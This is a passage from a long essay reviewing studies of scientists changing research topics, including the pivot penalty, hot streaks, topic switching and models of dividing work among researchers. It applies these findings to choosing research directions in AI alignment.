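The size of the effect suggests that something like this happened. If pivoting explained the entire fall, an increase of 0.025 in pivot size would have lowered the hit rate by 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, going from no pivot to a full one would lower it by 16 points, about three times the gap in the raw data and far more than the 5% of papers that are hits. Forced moves may do more harm than chosen ones, but pivoting can hardly explain the whole fall. The forced moves were also small on average, so we can infer little from the result about people who change field altogether.

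The second event was the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew researchers to a topic nobody had studied. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it. Every field contributed, and the median pivot size of these papers was 0.82. Because the papers were too recent to compare fairly by citations, Hill and colleagues judged each one by its journal's past hit rate.

COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals on average than other papers, as one might expect given the worldwide demand for results. But COVID-19 papers with larger pivots appeared in worse journals than those with smaller pivots, which cancelled most of the advantage. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse on average than papers on other subjects with pivots at or below the median.

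The pandemic rules out some explanations for the penalty. Most researchers who moved to COVID-19 did not do so because their previous work had failed, and a lack of interest in the new topic cannot explain the penalty. But researchers still chose whether to work on COVID-19 and how far to move from their earlier work. A virologist may have had patient samples, a suitable laboratory and relevant knowledge, while someone from a distant field may have written a quick paper on the side. The penalty was less steep when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person.

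Nobody was an expert on COVID-19 at the start of 2020, but people whose earlier work was closer to the disease did better. Expertise in a neighbouring subject can therefore be valuable even when the topic is new, as it is in alignment. However, virology and epidemiology already had shared methods that researchers could apply to the virus, and it is less clear which existing subjects alignment researchers should borrow from.

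Collaboration did not remove the penalty. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields and involved new coauthors unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new coauthors had more impact, but even for these teams, larger pivots were associated with less impact. The penalty appeared both with and without grant funding, and it shrank only slightly when Hill and colleagues adjusted for team size, new coauthors, funding, career stage and productivity together.

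They concluded that an organisation entering a new area may do better to hire people who already know it than to redirect its existing staff. They also thought funders should support a varied set of scientists in advance, since it is hard to move people quickly when a need arises.

### Whether the penalty lasts

Hill and colleagues did not track people who moved to a new area and stayed there, and they left open whether someone whose first attempt goes badly should give up or keep building expertise in the new field. Wang told Physics World that changing direction is a disadvantage "at least initially".

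The measure makes lasting benefits hard to see. It compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so if a researcher stays in a new area, later successes there soon count as small pivots. Hill and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they compared papers with all of an author's earlier work, but the new area becomes part of that record too. The data therefore show that the first papers after a move tend to do badly, but not that moving is bad for a career.

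Some evidence suggests that researchers recover after switching fields. Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields* describes an analysis of more than 14,000 physics authors by Tao Jia and colleagues. Those who entered a new field and stuck with it tended to write more highly cited papers than they had before. The study itself, *Become a better you* (2021), also reports that people who stayed on the same topic published no faster than those who moved into new areas.

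But people whose move goes badly are more likely to leave again. Those who stay are partly selected for success, so Jia and colleagues' result may overstate what a typical person gains by persisting.

Researchers thinking about entering alignment from another subject can accept a few weak papers at first if they expect to stay for ten years. If they change topic every two years, they may produce weak papers after each move and leave before getting much in return.

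The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, reviewed the preprint in 2025 but organised only one evaluation (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The anonymous reviewer praised the strong data and broad applicability but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results.

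Hill and colleagues had partly dealt with two of these concerns. They still found the penalty when they used fields instead of journals and when they counted citations over different periods. The second check matters because Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers take years to gain recognition. The concern about journals' preferences is harder to dismiss. If editors have become less willing to accept work from outsiders, the penalty could have grown without expertise becoming more valuable.

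The largest gap in this case is that it doesn't account for the benefits of pivoting. A paper that few people cite may still teach its author something useful for later work, or show others that an approach fails. *Nature*'s editors seem to see the penalty as a problem to solve. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, their editorial called for more encouragement and better incentives for people willing to explore. Wang similarly thinks institutions should offer protected time or pair newcomers with established scholars in the new field.

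### Switching between topics during a career

A pivot score describes a single paper. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examines how scientists move between topics over many years. Its main sample was 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals.

Zeng and colleagues built a network of each physicist's papers, linking any two that shared at least one reference. An algorithm then divided each network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. The researchers treated each cluster of three or more papers as a topic. To check these topics, they compared the subject codes that physics journals attach to papers, and found that papers in the same cluster tended to share codes.

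Zeng and colleagues found that most physicists worked on only a few topics, typically about four. Half of the physicists had more than 70% of their papers in their three largest topics. The number of topics per person hardly changed over the decades, but physicists switched between topics more often, as measured by the probability that two consecutive papers belong to different topics.

Someone who writes four papers on topic A and then four on topic B switches once in seven opportunities, while someone who alternates between the two topics across eight papers switches all seven times. The rise in switching therefore reflects more people working on several topics at once. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, the upward trend disappeared, which suggests that growth in the number of papers and scientists does not alone explain the trend.

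They then compared the most successful physicists with the rest:

| | Switching in roughly the first 12 years | Switching later |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the most papers | Less than average | More than average |
| The 10% with the most citations per paper | Less than average | Less than average |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that frequently switching topics may harm young scientists. They recommended that funders encourage them to concentrate, for instance through follow-up grants on the same topic and longer periods between appraisals.

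The evidence shows only an association, so it does not fully support this advice. As Zeng and colleagues suggest, a young physicist may switch often because the first topic was too difficult or dull to produce much. Telling that person to stay would then make things worse. Similarly, a senior physicist may publish a great deal and switch often because they run a large group whose students work on different topics.

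The sample is also limited to people who went on to publish at least 50 papers, although the results were similar with a threshold of 20. It leaves out people who stayed with a bad topic and left physics after five papers, as well as people who switched too often and left.

Frequent switchers' lower citations per paper are more consistent with the pivot study. Zeng and colleagues thought these researchers may seem less like leaders of any one field and so attract fewer citations. But a physicist who alternates between two familiar topics would usually have small pivots, since both topics appear in their recent papers. The two studies therefore describe different behaviour, and someone can work on several topics without repeatedly starting over.

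### Whether people who switch are more disruptive

Not all studies of switching favour focus. *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (Yang, 2025), a study of 1.4 million scientists described in a Nature careers article (2026), links switching to innovation. People who changed topic more often were more likely to challenge their field's accepted views and introduce new ideas, according to *What's the best way to change research fields*, Briefly's summary of the article.

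Yang's result does not directly contradict the pivot penalty. Work that challenges accepted views may attract few citations but can still score highly for disruption. So switching could make a paper less likely to be a hit but more likely to be disruptive.

Any link between switching and disruption may come partly from how newcomers choose references. Someone who has just entered a topic may not know its standard works and may cite obscure ones instead. Later papers that cite the newcomer's paper would then be less likely to cite those sources too, which raises its disruption score even if it has not replaced anything. This is plausible because large pivots tend to be low in conventionality. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* makes a similar objection to research on age, arguing that older scientists' lower scores show only that they choose references differently.

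Others think the difference is real. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote a study of 12.5 million scientists, says in Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age* that older researchers are less disruptive because they build on their own earlier work instead of pursuing new lines of research. If so, expertise has a drawback that counts of hit papers don't capture.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) studied 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, comparing the quarter who explored fields most with the quarter who explored least. Throughout their careers, the generalists' papers were more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive, but the generalists published substantially fewer papers each year. A hypothetical generalist who wrote two papers a year, each with an 8% chance of being disruptive, would on average produce as many disruptive papers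 as a specialist who wrote four, each with a 4% chance. The sample also leaves out generalists who published too little to keep their jobs for 40 years.

Disruptive work may require close knowledge of a topic. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* that disruptive papers usually replace earlier ideas within the same topic, often by solving a shared problem better. Among disruptive papers, the most disruptive stayed closest to the topic of the work they built on. This is compatible with Yang's result, because a newcomer can write such a paper. But the newcomer would have to stay long enough to understand the problem and why the existing solution is inadequate.

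## The case for exploring first and focusing afterwards

A researcher who stays with one topic long enough to understand it still has to choose that topic. Unusual combinations sometimes lead to exceptional papers, while work close to what a researcher already knows tends to do better on average, so both strategies might be right at different stages of a career. On this view, the order matters more than the balance, and researchers should try several topics before concentrating on one. The main evidence comes from research on hot streaks, periods when a person's most successful works cluster together.

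### Hot streaks

*Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured artists' success by auction prices, film directors' by IMDb ratings, and scientists' by citations over ten years. A scientist's most cited paper could come at any point in their sequence of papers, but their second most cited tended to be close to it. The two were consecutive about 1.57 times as often as chance would predict.

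To explain this, Liu and colleagues proposed a model in which each person has a typical level of success, rises to a higher level for a while (a hot streak), and then falls back. When they fitted the model to real careers, 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. The scientists' streaks most often lasted around 3.7 years. They began at random points in a career, and people published no more during them than at other times.

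### Measuring variety in a person's work

If streaks start at random points, neither age nor experience predicts them. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) therefore looked at what 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists were working on when a streak began. Dashun Wang led both this study and the pivot study.

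The team identified each scientist's topics using Zeng and colleagues' method, which groups a person's papers by the references they share. For artists, they used an image-recognition network to group about 800,000 images into styles. They grouped films by plot and cast.

They then measured how widely a person's work was spread across topics in a given period, using normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log n

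Here, n is the number of papers in the period, m is the number of topics, and each p is the share of the papers on one topic. If someone writes six papers and splits them evenly between two topics, both shares are 1/2. The top of the fraction is then log 2, or 0.69, and the bottom is log 6, or 1.79, so H is about 0.39. Other ways of dividing six papers give the following values:

| Topics of the six papers | H |
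|---|---|
| All on one topic | 0 |
| Five on one topic, one on another | 0.25 |
| Three on each of two topics | 0.39 |
| Three, two and one on three topics | 0.56 |
| Each on a different topic | 1 |

Dividing by log n makes the score depend on how much a person publishes. Twenty papers split evenly between two topics score only 0.23, so someone who published more during a streak could look more focused without changing their habits. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same number of papers before and after the start of each streak and got the same result.

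### Exploration followed by focus

For comparison, the team picked a random point in each career, treated it as the start of a streak, and repeated this 1,000 times. Scientists' work was more varied than chance would predict just before a real streak and more focused during it. After the streak, the variety of their work returned to the level expected by chance. Artists and directors showed the same pattern.

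To test whether the order mattered, Liu and colleagues divided careers into episodes. They measured scientists' entropy over two-year windows and called an episode exploration if entropy was above the person's own average, and exploitation, or focus, if it was below. When people moved from exploration to focus, a hot streak was more likely than the baseline to begin, by 19.2% for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. When they explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without having explored, a streak was less likely than the baseline to begin.

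For scientists, the 19.2% relative increase raises the chance that a shift from exploration to focus coincides with the start of a hot streak from 7.3% to only about 8.7%. Liu and colleagues called the effect modest and their evidence correlational. The university's press release, Northwestern Engineering's *What Was Really the Secret Behind Van Gogh's Success?*, went further and claimed that hot streaks "directly result" from exploring and then focusing.

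The pivot penalty and the finding that focus alone lowers the chance of a streak can both hold, because the two studies make different comparisons. Hill and colleagues counted papers that did well by the standards of their field. Liu and colleagues looked for periods in which people did better than they usually did, and defined focus relative to each person's own habits. A lifelong specialist could have many hit papers without a pronounced hot streak. We therefore can't infer from the 19.2% whether people who explore a lot do better than people who rarely explore.

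The chemist John Fenn is the team's example from science. Before his hot streak, he worked on subjects ranging from excitation on hot surfaces to dimers (pairs of joined molecules), and his entropy was 0.55, about what six papers would score if they were split three, two and one across three topics. During the streak he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a way of giving large molecules an electric charge so that instruments can weigh them, and his entropy fell to 0.25. That work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The streak came late in his career, so someone judging him a few years earlier might have seen only scattered interests.

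### Whether focus causes the success

Fenn's career also suggests that focus may not cause success. Once electrospray began to work, he had a good reason to keep working on it. Promising early results may lead people both to concentrate on a topic and to write highly cited papers about it. If so, a researcher who commits to a topic without such results may gain nothing.

Liu and colleagues ran several checks that make some versions of this explanation less likely. The most cited paper in a streak came before the second most cited as often as after it, whereas it should usually come first if a streak were one breakthrough followed by lesser papers that exploited it. Scientists were also less likely than expected by chance to concentrate on whichever of their earlier topics had the most citations so far, so they were not simply choosing topics by citations. They also did not receive more or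 larger grants when a streak began.

These checks cannot rule out signals that never appear in citation or grant records. A scientist may know that an experiment worked a year before anyone else reads about it, or may get an enthusiastic response to a talk from colleagues. The paper that first persuades a scientist to concentrate on a topic also may not become their most cited.

The controls deal better with differences between people. Exploratory scientists might be more talented or work in fields with more citations, but the comparison with random starting points uses the same careers. The pattern also held in each of six broad disciplines, for people with high and low impact, and for people who usually explored a lot or a little. It remained after the team adjusted for career stage, productivity and average impact.

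Collaboration is another possible cause. Scientists worked in smaller teams than expected before a streak and in larger ones during it, often with new collaborators, and larger teams might account for both the narrower range of topics and the citations. But Liu and colleagues found that the association seemed to strengthen when they controlled for authorship and collaboration. The streaks also did not depend on more prestigious coauthors or a move to a new institution. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that other causes they did not measure could still contribute.

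### Whether the streaks are real

The results also depend on the 2018 model identifying streaks correctly. Before fitting it, the researchers smoothed each career with a moving average that covered five papers or a tenth of the career, whichever was longer. In *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024), Higashide, Miura and colleagues argue that this smoothing can make a single hit look like a streak. In a career of 100 papers, one very large hit at paper 50 would raise the average for about ten papers around it.

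In a limited test, Higashide and colleagues fitted the model without smoothing and found that only about 30% of researchers had a streak. They got a similar figure, 35,495 of 100,000 researchers, with their own definition of a streak, which required at least three out of five consecutive papers to be among the person's most cited 10%. Streaks were also more common early and late in a career than in the middle, so they may not begin at random.

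Smoothing also makes it harder to tell whether focus or success came first. If the average starts to rise several papers before an isolated hit, the model may place the start of the streak before the hit. The work that seems to show people focusing at the start of a streak could then include work from both before and after the hit.

Higashide and colleagues' own results still support part of the case. With their stricter definition, researchers in a streak covered fewer topics over five papers than researchers who never had one, and their main topic was less likely to be new to them. This suggests that smoothing does not fully explain the link between success and focus. But the comparison is between different people, so it does not test whether researchers became more focused when a streak began, or whether they explored first.

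Citation habits alone could produce some of this link. Several papers on one topic reach the same readers, who may cite them together, and the author may cite the earlier papers in the later ones. Citation habits can't explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues found the same sequence with auction prices and film ratings. But reputation might have a similar effect on auction prices, if collectors pay more for paintings in an artist's recognised style. *Is your hot streak also your most disruptive streak?* (2026) reports that economists' work also scores higher for disruption during hot streaks, so the streaks may involve more than attention.

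### How long to explore

Even if exploring first and then focusing does cause success, researchers need to know when to switch. Liu and colleagues did not estimate how long exploration should last. They compared each streak with a period of equal length before it, and in another check with the preceding five years, but they chose these periods only for the analysis.

The sample also doesn't show the harm of exploring for too long, because it includes only scientists with at least 15 papers and careers of at least 20 years. Someone who spent five years trying different topics, found nothing and left research would not appear in it, but a person deciding whether to explore still faces that risk.

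Some evidence suggests that researchers should explore fairly close to their existing topics. *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape* (Zhang, Liu and Xia, 2023) found in six disciplines that extensive exploration was associated with lower impact and no lasting increase in output. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports better results for scientists who switched topics often early in their careers, but only to nearby ones. These findings favour mixing exploration and focus over a strict sequence. They also fit the pivot penalty, since researchers who move to nearby topics can keep using what they know.

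In about 80% of cases, scientists in the hot-streak data finished exploring by concentrating on a topic they had already worked on. Liu and colleagues could predict which one with 89% accuracy from how recent, popular and well cited each topic was, and from the size of the teams that worked on it. Always guessing the topic of the last paper before the streak was 64% accurate. However, they were predicting which topic successful scientists chose, not which would have made them successful, so a researcher with four half-developed topics can't use the method to decide which to keep.

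Some academics also focus first and explore later. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) examines about 5,000 academics who started a new research agenda after getting tenure. Their post-tenure papers on the new agenda had more impact than those on the old one, though their pre-tenure papers on the old agenda had the most impact. The old agenda may have had declining returns, which would be a reason to start exploring again. But the comparison leaves out people who tried to start a new agenda and failed.

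Research on other kinds of expertise gives weaker support for exploring first. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, athletes, musicians and chess players. Compared with people just below them, the very best had practised a wider range of disciplines when young and progressed more slowly at first.

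These comparisons are also vulnerable to selection bias. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the whole population but negatively correlated among the elite. Someone who reaches the elite after a slow start probably has other strengths that compensated, so slow starters within that group can look unusually good. Early breadth may likewise be a disadvantage for most people, even if those who succeed despite it do very well.

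Exploring first also seems unnecessary for some successful scientists. Some people in Liu and colleagues' data began their careers with a hot streak, so they had no earlier papers in which to explore, and their work was already focused. Higashide and colleagues found that early streaks often involved repeated work with the same few coauthors, who they suggested may include mentors and members of the mentors' groups. A student who joins such a group may benefit from exploration the mentor did years earlier.

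Newcomers to alignment have fewer established lines of work to join, so they have more reason to try several before choosing one. Some advice for new researchers in mechanistic interpretability follows this order, with short projects before longer ones. Knowing when to stop is likely to be harder than it was for Fenn, who could test whether electrospray gave usable measurements of large molecules. Matolcsi, for example, had no comparably clear test of ARC Theory's agenda.

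## The case for dividing the work among researchers

Trying several topics before settling on one takes time, and a researcher with no clear way to judge them may still choose the wrong one. A field can also explore by having specialists each stay with a different line of work. On this view, researchers should ask which approach would benefit most from one more person, and that may not be the one that looks most promising.

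Most of the support for this view comes from mathematical models and simulations. These can show how and under what conditions dividing the work might help, but not how much it has helped any real science.

### Why the best method may be the wrong choice

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. They all agreed that X-rays gave each chemist the better chance, so they all used X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never found it. Each chemist had made a reasonable choice, but the group would have done better if a few had built models, even though that looked less promising.

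Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that n people using method A find the answer with probability

0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n)

and that n people using method B find it, independently, with probability

0.3 × (1 − 0.5^n)

One person would have a 30% chance of solving the problem with method A and a 15% chance with method B. Each additional person using a method adds half as much to its chance of success as the one before. That chance can't exceed 60% for A or 30% for B, however many people use them, because a method may not suit the problem.

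If all ten people in a field use A, they have about a 60% chance of success. If six use A and four use B, A's chance falls only slightly, to 59.1%, while B's rises from zero to 28.1%. The chance that at least one method succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.591) × (1 − 0.281) = 0.706

or about 71%. The last four people on A were adding less than one percentage point between them, so the field loses almost nothing when they leave.

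Kitcher found that dividing researchers between methods is more likely to help when a field has many people, when methods improve quickly with extra effort, and when the weaker method isn't much worse than the stronger one. In the example, a field of two should put both people on A, but a field of three should put one on B. Other methods produce little until many people work on them. If a field is too small to bring even one such method to its ceiling, then in Kitcher's model everyone should work on the better one.

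The gain also depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If B could work only in cases where A also works, moving four people to B would slightly lower the field's chance of success. Two alignment agendas that rest on the same doubtful assumption therefore offer less protection than they appear to.

Researchers don't have to believe in a method to work on it. Kitcher thought that people who care about the success of the whole field can reasonably pursue an idea they consider inferior if enough others are pursuing the better one. Stubbornness can also keep people working on an unpopular idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Drift turned out to be right, but Kitcher took the same favorable view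 of Joseph Priestley, who was wrong about phlogiston and defended it long after most chemists had given it up.

### Competition for credit

In the example, someone who moves from A to B takes up a method that is half as likely to work. Kitcher argued that ambition can persuade people to do this. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If both methods succeed, a coin toss decides between them. The ten people then have these chances:

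| People on A and B | At least one method succeeds | Each person on A wins | Each person on B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 65.9% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| 8 and 2 | 68.8% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| 7 and 3 | 70.2% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| 6 and 4 | 70.6% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

The first person to move to B raises their chance of the prize from 6.0% to 10.5%, because they have no rivals there. A second person also gains by moving, from 6.2% to 7.9%, but a third would drop from 6.6% to 6.1%, so they stay on A. Competition therefore leaves eight people on A and two on B. With this split, the field has a 69% chance of success, which is close to the best possible and much better than if everyone had chosen the method most likely to work.

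Competition works less well when a method needs many people. Suppose that thirty people use A, that each method needs ten people to reach its maximum chance of success, and that the first few add very little. Under the formula Kitcher used for such methods, someone who moves to B alone has about a 0.6% chance of the prize, compared with 2% for staying, so nobody moves. If six people move together, each has about a 2.3% chance. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory heads who can take a whole group with them. The founder of a new alignment agenda may similarly need to recruit several people before it makes sense for any of them to join.

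Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this priority rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes. If one team has found a molecule's structure, society gains little when another team finds it again. According to the summary of Strevens's argument in Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), researchers would also spread out if science rewarded every programme for its expected contribution, but the priority rule draws more of them to the programmes with the best prospects, since coming second earns nothing.

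Romero objects that the winner takes the credit even if the discovery is false. Journals publish experiments before anyone has repeated them. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark findings in cancer research and succeeded with only 11%. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had about as many citations as the others. The priority rule also gives researchers little reason to check each other's work. This could be a serious problem in alignment, since none of the ten papers in Navaie's sample cited an independent replication.

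A field also has to keep its unusual lines of work going after their founders retire. O'Connor, in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, each either conservative or risk-taking. Conservative projects succeeded 80% of the time, while risky ones succeeded less often but earned more credit when they did. In every round, an old laboratory closed and a student from a highly successful one founded a replacement. Risk-taking could spread even when it earned less credit on average, because the few most successful laboratories trained the next generation. But O'Connor thought success with risky projects might be hard to teach. When students took risks without inheriting their supervisor's success rate, conservative laboratories were more likely to take over.

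### How a field can abandon a good method

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each method is. In reality, people learn this by trying methods, so they stop learning about a method when nobody uses it.

Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes ulcers. It is hard to blame researchers for believing such a large and careful study, but too many of them believed it at once.

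The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this as a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. In every round, each researcher uses the method that currently looks better, then updates their estimates using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If early results make the better method look bad and everyone sees them, they may all abandon it. The group then collects no more data on that method, so nothing corrects the mistake. Overrating a method is less dangerous, because researchers keep using it and eventually see how well it works.

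In Zollman's simulations, some groups formed a ring in which each person saw the results of only two others. These groups settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. Misleading results reached only a few people at first, and the rest kept testing the method.

Stubborn members can also keep a group from abandoning a method too early, much as slow learners helped March's organisation. Suppose a method works half the time but starts badly, with two successes in ten attempts, while the alternative seems to work 45% of the time. One researcher's initial belief carries the weight of four earlier attempts, two of them successful. This researcher now estimates the method's success rate at (2 + 2) / (4 + 10), or 29%, and switches to the alternative. Another researcher's initial belief carries the weight of 100 attempts, 50 of them successful. This researcher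 estimates the rate at (50 + 2) / (100 + 10), or 47%, and keeps using the method.

When Zollman gave all researchers very strong initial beliefs, groups that shared everything did best. Stubborn researchers who heard from few colleagues often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A field therefore benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough to test each method and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that keep approaches diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

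Limiting communication may help less outside Zollman's model. The model's two methods worked 50% and 49.9% of the time, so misleading results were common. If one method were clearly better, sharing results quickly would probably do less harm. Researchers who communicated less would also miss useful information about errors and techniques, a loss the model leaves out.

Sharing can cause a different problem even if nobody is misled. O'Connor cites an argument by Kummerfeld and Zollman that every scientist has a reason to leave risky experiments to others. The less promising method goes untested if everyone waits for someone else to test it.

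### Followers and mavericks

Most researchers on a topic aren't racing to find one answer, so Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled a topic as a landscape. Each point on a 101 by 101 grid represents a different approach, which is a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The point's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Scientists start on the flat ground around two hills, without knowing where the hills are.

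Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching:

- **Controls** ignore everyone else and climb by trial and error.
- **Followers** look at the eight neighbouring points and move to the best one that somebody has already explored, if it is higher than their own.
- **Mavericks** try to avoid approaches that others have taken.

Groups of ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs. Groups of ten followers never did, and even groups of 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs. All-maverick communities did far better than communities of controls or followers. In mixed communities, mavericks also led followers to discover more, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought such mixtures would be ideal in many areas of research.

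The followers did poorly partly because of the rule they obeyed. Many who started far from a hill circled along their own trails or each other's. Real researchers who build on other people's work can read about a discovery anywhere in their field and go straight to working on it.

The model also makes exploring unrealistically easy. Every move takes one step, no matter how unfamiliar the new approach is, and a scientist who reaches a point always learns its true value. Mavericks therefore get the benefits of novelty without having to learn anything first, whereas Hill and colleagues' data suggest that working on unfamiliar topics puts researchers at a substantial disadvantage.

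In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued that seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. They found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's reasoning and concluded that the pair's model had not established a case for dividing the work. They also generalised the model's landscape and came to doubt that learning from others helps much when a topic is complex.

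Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that the original model seems to favour a community made up only of mavericks, which would mean everyone explores and nobody develops what they find. Thoma blamed this result on implausible modelling choices and built an alternative in which the two kinds of scientist benefit each other under some conditions. The case for mixing them therefore depends heavily on how scientists in the model move and what they can see.

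### More risk as a field matures

Andrey Rzhetsky, Jacob Foster, Ian Foster and James Evans (2015) based their landscape on real discoveries. According to UChicago Medicine, they built a network of linked molecules much like the one in Foster and colleagues' work on risky projects. They tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer to see how many experiments each would have needed to uncover the network.

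The efficient strategies became riskier over time, with searches for links between increasingly distant molecules. Scientists had instead concentrated more and more on important molecules that others had already studied heavily.

An invented example shows why the best strategy changes. Suppose a field knows ten important molecules, which make 45 pairs, and a third of these pairs have a real connection. Among more distant molecules, only one pair in ten does. The field should test the important molecules first, because each experiment is more than three times as likely to find a connection. Once it has tested all 45 pairs, it should move to the more distant molecules, because more experiments on the important ones would find nothing new.

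Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing more failed experiments would speed up discovery, a benefit that Foster and colleagues' break-even calculation leaves out.

In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Evans blames the growing caution partly on funding that makes it hard to spread risk across several projects. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, replies that the study is observational, so it can't rule out that scientists had good scientific reasons for their choices. The statistician John Ioannidis adds that synthesis and gradual progress can be worth more than disruptive innovation.

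Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works in new fields, where many experiments succeed. Alignment is a young field, but the study doesn't necessarily support concentrating on a few central alignment problems now and taking more risks later. The researchers in the study already knew what a molecule was and could test whether two of them were connected. People in a preparadigmatic field may still be arguing about which concepts to use, so they can't assume that the problems that look central now will be worth concentrating on.

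### A simulation with language models as researchers

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates individual careers and whole fields together. Over ten simulated years, language models acting as researchers choose topics, submit papers, review each other's submissions and apply for grants, and they leave if they run out of money.

Explorers tended to move to distant topics, cautious explorers often moved to nearby ones, and exploiters mostly continued their earlier work. All started with equal funding and reputation. Their careers went as follows:

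| | Explorers | Cautious explorers | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 29.8% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Chance of at least one paper in the most cited 10% | 62% | 84% | 81% |
| Still active after ten years | 41% | about 53% | about 53% |

Cautious explorers did about as well as exploiters, and distant explorers did worse than both. This agrees with Yang, Ke and colleagues' finding that real scientists who often switched to nearby topics early on had more impact later.

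Jin and colleagues also varied the mix of strategies while keeping other settings the same. Fields with mostly explorers covered more topics at first, but many explorers ran out of money and the range of topics narrowed. Fields with mostly cautious explorers stayed more diverse over the decade. They also ended with an average of 8.5 more active topics, out of 53, than fields with mostly exploiters. In these simulations, making each researcher as adventurous as possible did not produce the broadest field.

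These results are weak evidence about real researchers, because the simulated ones don't do research. They choose existing computer science papers and submit them as their own, and other language models review the titles and abstracts. An explorer can enter a new topic by submitting a paper that real experts spent years on, so the simulation leaves out most of the effort of learning a new field. This may be why one result contradicts Hill and colleagues' data. In the simulation, accepted papers furthest from the author's recent work received about twice as many citations as those closest to it, whereas in real science large pivots receive fewer.

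### Recognising success

Kitcher and Strevens assume that only one approach needs to succeed, as when a team finds a molecule's structure. Alignment agendas may instead each supply part of an answer, in which case spreading people thinly could leave every part unfinished.

The models also assume that researchers can recognise success. Kitcher's chemists can tell whether a proposed structure is correct, and Zollman's researchers can count how often a method works. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists always learn the true value of an approach, and Rzhetsky and colleagues' experiments reveal whether two molecules are connected. In a preparadigmatic field, people may disagree about whether a result is a success.

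In the ten-person example, suppose a method that doesn't find the right answer has a 50% chance of producing a wrong one that looks just as convincing. With everyone on A, the field gets the right answer about 60% of the time. With six people on A and four on B, the two methods will sometimes give conflicting answers. If the field chooses between them at random, it gets the right answer only 57% of the time, slightly less than with everyone on A. If it always prefers A's answer when the two conflict, that rises to 65%. To reach the full 71%, it would need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

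## Whether expertise keeps its value when a field's methods change

A field that divides its work among specialists relies on their skills staying useful. People tend to do worse when they move away from what they know, and this pivot penalty suggests that skills usually do stay useful. But the penalty is an average over many fields and decades, and most of those years probably passed without a major change in methods. When methods change quickly, staying close to earlier work might become the riskier choice.

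### Machine learning after 2012

In December 2012, three researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that set a new record on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Neural networks with many layers had existed for decades, but most people in machine learning considered them impractical to run and theoretically inelegant. Over the next ten years, deep learning, the study of such networks, displaced much of the older statistical work at the field's leading conferences.

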